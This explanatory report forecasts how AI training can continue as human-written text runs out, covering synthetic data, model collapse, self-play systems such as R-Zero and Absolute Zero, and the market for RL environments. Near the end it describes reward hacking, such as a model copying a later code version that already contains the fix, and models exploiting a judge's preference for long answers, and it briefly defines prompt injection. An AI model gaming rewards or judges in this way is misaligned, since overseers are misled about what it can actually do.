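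These figures come from companies that publish their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how much text they use, but computing power gives an indirect estimate for the rest of the industry. Epoch AI reports that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The formula D = √(20C/6) gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size, close to the size of Qwen3's dataset. Fivefold yearly growth in compute implies √5, or 2.2-fold, yearly growth in text, which would exhaust 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028 if developers spent all their compute on pretraining.

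AI developers increasingly use their computing power for reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-made data, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. Epoch AI expects this shift to slow the growth of human-made datasets, but still thinks developers could use up public human text before 2030. It thinks images, video and synthetic text will probably let training runs keep growing until then.

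A levelling-off in dataset size could also mean that good text is already scarce. A developer who finds that the next 30 trillion tokens are mostly poor will stop adding text long before using the whole stock, and the published totals will look the same as if the developer had found a better use for its compute. If developers keep adding text, they seem most likely to run out between 2027 and 2030. There is a substantial chance that they will stop first, in which case their datasets will never reach the size of the stock.

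### What the date implies for each milestone

Developers who want their models to keep improving must achieve growth without new human text by roughly the exhaustion date. They can pass this test for a while by repeating text, because each document counts once in the test but three to five times in the effective stock. A developer that had used every good page once could therefore keep enlarging its training runs 2.7-fold a year for another 1.1 to 1.6 years without any new text. That might be long enough for two generations of models, but the gains would then fade. An examiner should therefore ask how often a developer repeated its text before concluding that it had found a lasting substitute.

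Published totals aren't enough to tell whether anyone has passed the test already. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines the size of a dataset as the number of distinct examples, but developers often report all the tokens a model processed, including repeats. Some totals also include synthetic data. Alibaba has said that earlier Qwen models generated part of Qwen3's training text. The amount of distinct human text used to train these models could therefore have stayed level or fallen while the totals doubled.

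Running out of human-written text does not set a deadline for training without human tasks or answers. This milestone allows any amount of human text in pretraining. It rules out human-made tasks and answers, which can run short at a different time. A text shortage would mainly affect the milestone by changing budgets, since a developer who gains less from pretraining has more reason to spend on other kinds of training.

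The date when human-written text runs out is least useful for estimating when AI systems could learn from scratch. Developers will still have the text they have collected, and a shortage of additional text gives them no reason to stop using it.

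## Measuring how well model-written text replaces human text

Developers who run short of human text can have models write plenty more. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were writing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But it is uncertain how much a new model learns from such text, and some researchers have argued that training on it makes models worse.

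### The argument that models degrade

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A simple example shows the cause. Suppose the human data are 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The first model fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It then generates 100 new numbers, and the next model fits only those. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is slightly smaller than the average squared distance from the true mean. Each fit therefore has, on average, 99% of the previous variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. With 10,000 numbers per round, it would still be about 99% of the original.

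Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in a variance estimated from 100 samples, but the variance still shrinks in the long run. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves this for samples of fixed size. The variance shrinks because chance errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

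Rare items disappear first. If a phrase would appear twice in a sample on average, there is a 14% chance that it won't appear at all, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare items early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta that was first fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote a 64-token continuation of each, and the next generation of the model trained on these continuations. Performance was measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.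 When none of the original articles were kept, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation trained this way produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed into every generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

### Adding synthetic text to human text

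Developers keep their human text after training a model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with a model's output and adding the output to it. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so they only stand in for human text.

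Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, the error of the nth model is n when synthetic data replace the old data. When they are added, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds the error is 100 in one case and 1.63 in the other. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise contributes only 1/n² to the squared error.

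This result rules out runaway damage in the regression model, but that isn't enough for a developer who needs a substitute for human text, because each synthetic batch still leaves the regression slightly worse than a fit to the original data alone. The reply's finding also has exceptions. In a test with a face-image generator, the error continued to rise slowly even when the researchers kept all the data, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

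Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argued that mixing doesn't solve the problem. They also studied linear regression, but asked what happens as the total amount of data grows while the synthetic share stays fixed. For large datasets, they found approximately

error = σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, d the number of quantities to estimate, σ² the noise, p the synthetic share, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data depart from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second untouched, so the error stops falling at p²c². They conclude that a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause collapse. That is correct in their sense of the word, but because the share is squared, the floor at 1% is 2,500 times lower than at 50%.

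Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments with language models give weaker support. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed its improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this. The formula compares mixtures of the same total size, but a developer who has run out of human text can't replace a synthetic token with a fresh human one. The formula also takes c² as given, although a developer can lower it by discarding wrong answers. Dohmatob and colleagues say such filtering still needed rigorous study.

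Part of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some count any increase in error, others only an increase without limit, and others the loss of rare cases. In one earlier experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer worked on both the Gerstgrasser paper and this review, so he is not a neutral judge, but separating the definitions is useful. He and his colleagues think catastrophic failure is unlikely while human text remains in the mix, but some loss of rare material is likely. A forecaster should therefore check whether a model trained partly on synthetic text still handles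 uncommon subjects well, because an average score can hide this loss.

### How developers make synthetic text

In the collapse experiments, models mostly imitated their training data and nobody corrected the results. Developers use more selective methods. The most common for pretraining is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web pages. Each rewrite starts from a page that a person wrote, so it can preserve rare facts that the model would seldom produce unprompted.

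In textbook-style generation, the developer supplies only a topic or a few keywords, and the model writes a chapter from what it learned in training. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. It produces clear explanations, but errors and gaps in what the model learned carry over into the text.

In distillation, developers train a model, usually a small one, to imitate a larger model's text or its probabilities for every possible next token. The smaller model learns more per token from the probabilities. After "the capital of Australia is", human text gives one answer, while the larger model may assign 95% to "Canberra" and 3% to "Sydney", so the smaller model also learns which mistake is plausible. Distillation makes good small models cheaply, but the largest model in the world has no larger model to imitate.

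The last method adds a checker, so that developers train only on answers that pass. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data most promising in fields where such checks are easy, such as mathematics and programming. They cited AlphaGeometry, a geometry program trained only on synthetic data, but said it was unclear whether its success would extend to ordinary language.

### What controlled experiments found

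*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of how the share of synthetic text affects training. The researchers trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Synthetic text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training data, and they measured how well each model predicted human text. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web pages. But when the datasets were large, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text needed only a tenth to a fifth as many tokens to reach the same error as models trained on web text alone. Two thirds rephrased text worked about as well, although larger models did slightly better with one third.

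Textbook-style text was less useful, and models trained on it alone did notably worse than models trained on web pages. Models trained on a mix with one-third textbook-style text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a two-thirds share stayed behind. In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%, and the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% for small models and datasets. Rephrased text helped at every scale tested, which limits how widely *Strong Model Collapse* applies, but the textbook results resemble what its theory predicts.

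The five- to tenfold gain probably overstates what a leading developer would get, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text. Developers already remove most of the junk that rephrasing cleans up. The gain also depended on the comparison text in *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by Datology AI, a company with a commercial interest in large gains. Models with 8 billion parameters learned 7.7 times faster from the study's rephrased text than from RedPajama, a general web collection, but only 2.7 times faster than from an earlier synthetic dataset.

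Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stricter comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased, and averaged the results of 12 tests. Models trained on the best filtered web collection scored 13.77 out of 100. Rewriting pages as maths problems raised the score to 15.31, and rewriting them as tables raised it to 14.83, but rewriting them in an encyclopaedia style lowered it to 13.14. Models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks and stories, scored 10.33. The tests included maths word problems and questions about tables, so these two formats may have helped partly by giving the models practice at those tests.

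Both studies also varied the size of the generator. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent gain from generators above about 1 billion parameters, and one with 27 billion scored slightly worse than one with 1 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from presenting the page's own content in a form that is easier to learn from, because larger generators should have done better if rephrasing worked mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge.

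Developers disclose little about their training data mixtures. The unusually open *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, made for a 20-trillion-token mix. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mix. The report doesn't give the synthetic share, but it would be about 40% of the mix if every synthetic token entered once. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) puts the typical share in successful projects below 20%, so practice may be changing quickly or differ widely between developers.

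### Where new information can come from

A model's output depends on its training data, its prompt and chance, so training a later model on that output can't teach it a fact about the world that none of these contained. Synthetic text can do more than repackage what people wrote only if something adds information or works out conclusions that the model could not previously reach immediately.

A checker adds information because it rejects some of the answers a model is likely to give. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. If it makes 20 independent attempts at each problem, it will solve about 88% of them at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). A developer who keeps only the correct attempts has a training set much better than the model's usual output. Each success also carries log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of information, because its probability was one in ten. The method needs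 a supply of problems, which models may or may not be able to write themselves.

Human selection works in the same way but is less exact. When users publish the best of several drafts, or editors discard the false ones, their choices add human judgement to model-written text. A classifier can imitate this filtering, but it adds only the judgement it learned from its training data.

A model can also use extra computation to produce better text than it would write immediately. It may need thousands of tokens of working to solve a puzzle, and developers can then train it to reach the solution more directly. A model can also answer a question many times and keep the most common answer. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. But if the model has learned a false belief, the majority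 will repeat it. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a maths model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds of training on its own labels, and that further rounds added little or did harm.

The other source is the world outside the model. A laboratory result, a sensor reading or a customer's complaint can contain facts that nobody had written down before. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will probably need to learn from such data to surpass human knowledge of the real world. This data is slower to collect than model-written text, and customers' complaints are new human text.

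A model that rephrases a page adds only a little of its own knowledge to the facts already there. Training on the rephrased text can still help another model learn more from the page, much as a student learns more from a chapter by working through questions on it. But this benefit must eventually run out, because repeatedly rewriting a page about bridges can't establish the strength of an untested alloy.

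### Converting the results into extra years

To turn a measured gain into time, a forecaster needs to know how many fresh human tokens one synthetic token can replace. Call this value v. Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion human tokens and 5 trillion synthetic ones does as well as a model trained on 13 trillion human tokens. The 5 trillion synthetic tokens have then done the work of 3 trillion, so v is 0.6. If synthetic text makes up a share s of the training data, it multiplies the supply of human text by

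m = 1 + v × s / (1 − s)

and delays the date when text runs out by ln(m) / ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor of datasets. In the example, m is 1.3, which adds about three months if datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. The table gives the delay in months for other values at the same growth rate.

| Synthetic share | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 33% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
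| 50% | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 67% | 8 | 13 | 19 |

Taking the five- to tenfold gain in Kang and colleagues' study at face value would add 1.6 to 2.3 years to the forecast, but it would count some gains twice. The usual estimate of the stock already allows for filtering, which explains part of the gain over unfiltered pages. It also allows for repetition, and rephrasing is another way of reusing a page. If a page is worth four readings with repetition alone and six with both repetition and rephrasing, then rephrasing multiplies the supply by only 1.5.

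A delay of five to thirteen months seems reasonable, which would move the middle estimate for when text runs out from June 2027 to between November 2027 and July 2028. This assumes that synthetic text makes up between a third and two thirds of the data and is worth as much per token as fresh human text. Rephrased text still helped at those shares in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The delay could be shorter, since the models in those experiments had at most 3 billion parameters and went through only one round of synthetic training. It could be longer for mathematics and programming, where checkers let developers use computing power to produce reliable new text.

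The delay is short because a fixed amount of human text soon becomes a small part of a growing dataset. If a developer stopped adding human text but kept enlarging its dataset 2.7-fold each year, the synthetic share would be 63% after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three. The experiments support a 63% share for rephrased text, but Kang and colleagues found no advantage over web text when all the data were rephrased.

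These measurements therefore help estimate when AI systems could keep improving without new human text, provided that developers rephrase only pages they already had. They are almost no help in estimating when systems could train without human tasks or answers, because getting better at predicting text doesn't show that AI-made exercises could replace human ones in law or medicine. They also don't help estimate when systems could learn from scratch, because the models that generated the text in these studies had learned from human text.

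## Testing whether models improve on tasks they set themselves

Rephrasing web pages can provide more training text, but models also train on exercises, most of which people have written or collected. Since 2025, several groups have had a base model write its own exercises and learn by solving them. These experiments are the most direct evidence on when systems could train without tasks or answers from people.

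### How Absolute Zero works

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues had one model both propose programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns, with one of the three hidden. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the model may have to predict the output for the input 5, or find an input that makes the program return 11. When the program is hidden, the model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program.

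Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. The software rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs in the two runs. For the rest, the output of the run becomes the correct answer.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle several times, and the interpreter checks each attempt. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on examples that the model didn't see.
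4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and otherwise 1 − r

If the model solves a puzzle in none of eight attempts, the proposer gets no reward. Two successes give r = 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. Eight successes also give no reward, because the model has nothing left to learn from a puzzle it always solves. The highest reward, 0.875, is for a puzzle the model solves only once. As the model improves, the reward for familiar puzzles falls, which pushes it towards harder ones.

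The exact formula for the proposer's reward seems to matter little. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that peaks when half the attempts succeed, and final accuracy fell by 2%. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the average score dropped from 46.8 to 45.4. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train its task generator.

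### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of coding problems and six of maths problems, and compared them with models trained on curated tasks. All the models in this table have about 7 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
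| Qwen2.5-Coder | AceCoder, 22,000 coding tasks | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | ORZ, 57,000 maths tasks | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher on average than ORZ, its strongest rival, but it started from a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code. When Absolute Zero started from plain Qwen2.5, it scored 1.8 points lower than ORZ. Tasks the models set themselves worked about as well as curated ones, and which worked better depended on the starting model.

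The maths gains are more surprising, because Absolute Zero trained only on programming puzzles. Models trained on curated coding tasks gained 0.65 points in maths on average, while the two Absolute Zero models gained 10.9 and 15.2. Some of the gain may be skill the base models already had but seldom showed. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of plain Qwen2.5 averaged 46.7 on the same tests, almost exactly the same as Absolute Zero. Individual results are also noisy. The AIME, an American maths contest, has 30 problems a year, so the coding model's rise from 3.3% to 10% on the 2025 contest means it solved three problems instead of one.

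The larger coding models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when other researchers trained it on human-written maths problems.

### Replacing the program run with a vote

A Python interpreter can't check the answer to a maths question written in ordinary words unless somebody first turns the question into a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead relies on the model's agreement with itself. It uses two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and trains the solver to give that answer more often.

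The challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, it earns 1 if five out of ten answers match, 0.4 if eight match and nothing if all ten match. In each round the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven answers match.

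The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. According to the scores on the *R-Zero* project page, 84% of that gain came in the first round. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 49.2 to 54.7, with 76% of the gain in the first round.

Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on maths problems with human-supplied answers, which provides the comparison needed to test this milestone. The model's average score was 42.6 before training, 49.9 after R-Zero and 50.5 after training on the human-labelled problems. The self-made questions therefore produced about 92% of the gain from human-labelled ones. Training on human-labelled problems after R-Zero worked better than either method alone, so a developer who had such problems would still want to use them.

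The gains outside maths are harder to measure. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, R-Zero raises the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 37.4 to 51.5 according to the project page, but from 50.6 to 55.5 according to the paper. The reported gain is therefore about 14 points or 5, depending mostly on how the researchers measured the starting model.

### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's improvement doesn't last. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model over five rounds. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the voted answers against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and, separately, from Google's Gemini. The fifth-round score comes from a rerun by Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *R-Diverse*.

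| Round | Maths score | Voted answers right, by GPT-4o | Voted answers right, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |
| 5 | 42.9 | – | – |

By the fifth round, the model had lost nearly everything it had gained. One likely cause is that the voted answers get worse as the questions get harder. R-Zero also selects questions that the solver answers inconsistently, where voting is least reliable. Once the solver has trained on a wrong answer, it gives that answer more consistently, so the next vote is more likely to confirm the mistake. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap, and addresses it by training the same model as a verifier that filters out popular but wrong answers.

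Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, though. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of the answers it chose by vote were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse, with a loss of variety.

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became repetitive. They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero penalises repetition only within a batch, and only when the wording is similar. The challenger can therefore write a question about chickens and rabbits in one round and one about cars and bicycles in the next without penalty, even though both lead to the same pair of equations.

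R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and lowers the challenger's reward when new questions resemble them. To compare reasoning instead of wording, a separate code model turns each question into a short program, and software measures how similar the programs are. The solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30% of its training set. With these changes, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and the maths score reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Removing the memory penalty and the practice on old questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, and comparing wording instead of reasoning lowered it by 2.1. Improvement had slowed to about a point a round, and five rounds are too few to tell whether the score would keep rising.

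A few human examples can also make the tasks a model writes more varied. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, GPT-5.5 produced about 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4 about 12. When the researchers supplied a standard collection of 175 instructions to start from, the figure rose to 29, more than the 20 in the collection. But a system that starts from such examples still depends on human tasks, so an examiner should ask whether a self-play system used any.

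Other researchers have drawn tasks from documents. In *SPICE* (2025), from a group that includes researchers at Meta, a model reads a document, writes a question about it and then answers the question without seeing the document. Scores rose by about nine points in maths and ten in general reasoning. Yue and colleagues used a similar method in *Dr. Zero*, where the model that proposes questions writes ones that take different numbers of searches to answer. Documents supply facts that the model may lack and make its questions more varied. But people wrote the documents, so these methods reduce the need for exercises written by people but do not meet the full test.

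### Work that no program can mark

Yu and colleagues surveyed the research on self-play by language models and found that most of it concerns fields where software can check the answers. Software can't check essays or medical consultations this way, so another model usually has to judge them. A weak judge is a serious problem because, in reinforcement learning, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, for example, the model learns to write long ones.

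To test how easily judges are misled, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of answers in which a judge might prefer the worse one for its length, formatting or confident tone. None of the nine judges they tested chose the better answer more than 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, the judges were right between 64% and 84% of the time. If people write the rubrics, the training still depends on human ways of marking, so a fully automatic system would have to write rubrics that work about as well.

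*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* adds a judge to the challenger and solver. If the judge in the final test of such a system is a model like the one used in training, a higher score may only mean that the system has learned what that kind of judge prefers.

### Whether training adds abilities

Even where self-play raises scores, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. This affects the forecast because a model that gains new abilities could keep building on them. If training only improves reliability, self-set tasks give each base model a limited boost, and further progress has to come from better pretraining.

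Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on Absolute Zero, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose training raises a base model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 60% but lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But in 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first.

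Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the working on 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved, 24 had at least one valid solution. Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

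All of these trained models had learned from tasks that people supplied. Chae and colleagues ran the same test on Absolute Zero's coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models again did better than the base models with few attempts and worse with many, although the gap at many attempts wasn't statistically significant. The trained models' outputs also became less varied. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play remains limited by what the base model can already do.

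NVIDIA researchers had argued in *ProRL* (2025) that such experiments stop too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, whereas R-Zero's solver trains for 45 steps in three rounds. After the longer training, the model could solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some maths tests the range of problems the trained model could solve stayed the same or shrank. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if the tasks come in a suitable order.

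The two positions differ less than they seem to. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a solution is "beyond" it only in the sense that finding it would take impractically many attempts. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model has a 30% chance of getting each one right. It would find the whole proof about once in 30 billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raised the chance per step to 90%, the model would succeed in about 12% of attempts. Training would have made each step more reliable, producing a proof that nobody could in practice have obtained from the base model.

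A model that becomes more reliable at small steps can therefore gain new abilities, but only if training lasts long enough and the tasks keep getting harder. *ProRL* offers some evidence of this, though its tasks came from outside the model. The published self-play runs are much shorter, so for now it seems safer to assume that self-set tasks give each base model a limited gain than that they produce continuing progress.

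### AlphaProof and its million human problems

DeepMind's AlphaProof shows what this kind of training can achieve with a perfect checker and a large supply of problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can verify every step. Its training method derives from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants had solved. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

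AlphaProof started with the human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention, then learned mostly from proofs it found itself. But practically all of its main training problems were derived from human ones. DeepMind collected about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language, and a model translated them into about 80 million formal statements, an average of about 80 versions per problem. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problem it was trying to solve and practised on those.

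The translations didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean accepts only valid proofs. AlphaProof therefore had two things that R-Zero lacked: a varied set of problems, and answers that stay correct as the problems get harder. Its success is strong evidence that a checker can replace most human answers in mathematics, but little evidence about whether a model could also have come up with the million problems.

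### Judging a new result

Claims about self-improving models now appear almost every month. How much each one should change a forecast depends on four details, the first of which is the starting model. Most of these experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, which respond unusually well to this kind of training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised the maths scores of some Qwen models, but mostly failed to do so for Llama models. A gain is stronger evidence if it also appears in another family of models and exceeds the gain from random rewards.

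The method used to check answers affects how long the gains can last. An interpreter or proof checker is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, whereas a vote or a model's judgement tends to become less reliable as problems get harder. Even measuring this accuracy can be uncertain. In Huang and colleagues' two sets of checks, the accuracy of the third round's answers was 63% when judged with GPT-4o and 49% when judged with Gemini. A paper that relies on votes or judges should report their accuracy for each round, preferably measured against answers that people have verified.

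R-Zero seemed to improve steadily for three rounds, but its performance later declined. A paper that reports only its best round may leave out a later decline, so readers should look for results from well after the peak. They should also check the size of the models. The self-play experiments in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and took longer to decline in R-Zero, so the leading models might do better, but none of these experiments tested that.

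The last thing to check is whether the gains carry over to fields the model didn't practise. After practising only maths, R-Zero's smaller model improved from 20.9 to 27.6 on SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate subjects. This is encouraging, but the average doesn't show which subjects improved, and better reasoning can raise exam scores without teaching the model any law or medicine. Training without human tasks or answers already works for a while in maths and programming, so clear gains in law or history would bring the estimated date forward more than another ten points in maths would, provided the model had set and marked its own exercises and human experts had graded only the final exam.

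## Measuring how much expert labour training still needs

Small models can improve at mathematics and programming on exercises they set themselves, but the companies that train the leading models still pay people to write exercises and methods for marking them. A company that could get the same results without this work would eventually stop paying for it. The amount of expert labour behind each task is therefore a rough measure of how far developers are from training without human tasks or answers.

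### What developers buy

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments how this market works. A typical product is a working copy of a spreadsheet program, which determines what the model can do and what happens when it clicks or types. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a checker that compares the result with a reference solution. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often contains only one.

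Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 start-ups that build RL environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Software engineers build the environment. Doctors, lawyers or accountants then design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a high score. Laboratories also build their own environments, and they find many of these experts through companies such as Mercor and Surge.

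### How builders make and repair a task

Programming tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, because programmers have left a public record of problems and their solutions. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, a public collection that they expect resembles the laboratories' own. It starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to existing software. An automatic filter keeps the accepted requests that describe the problem clearly and include tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and software then runs the tests with and without the programmer's change. At least one test must fail without the change, every failing test must pass with it, and tests that already passed must still pass. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests.

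Tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so a second expert may have to check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a copy of a software project may include later versions that already contain the fix, which the model can copy. The builder has to block that shortcut, run the model again and look for the next one. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

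### Prices and shortages

Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with rare programming tasks at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, which sells programming environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task during reinforcement learning, so a bad task can waste more on computing power than it cost to buy.

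Suppliers disagree about what limits production. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are only so many good people his company can hire. It builds tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and this takes people skilled at attacking AI systems. He warns that expanding too fast would "just produce slop".

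Both men sell environments, so they benefit if customers believe good ones are scarce. Their disagreement still matters for a forecast. If quality control is the main limit, models that can find faulty tasks would soon reduce the need for people. A shortage of top experts would last longer, because models would have to match those experts before replacing them.

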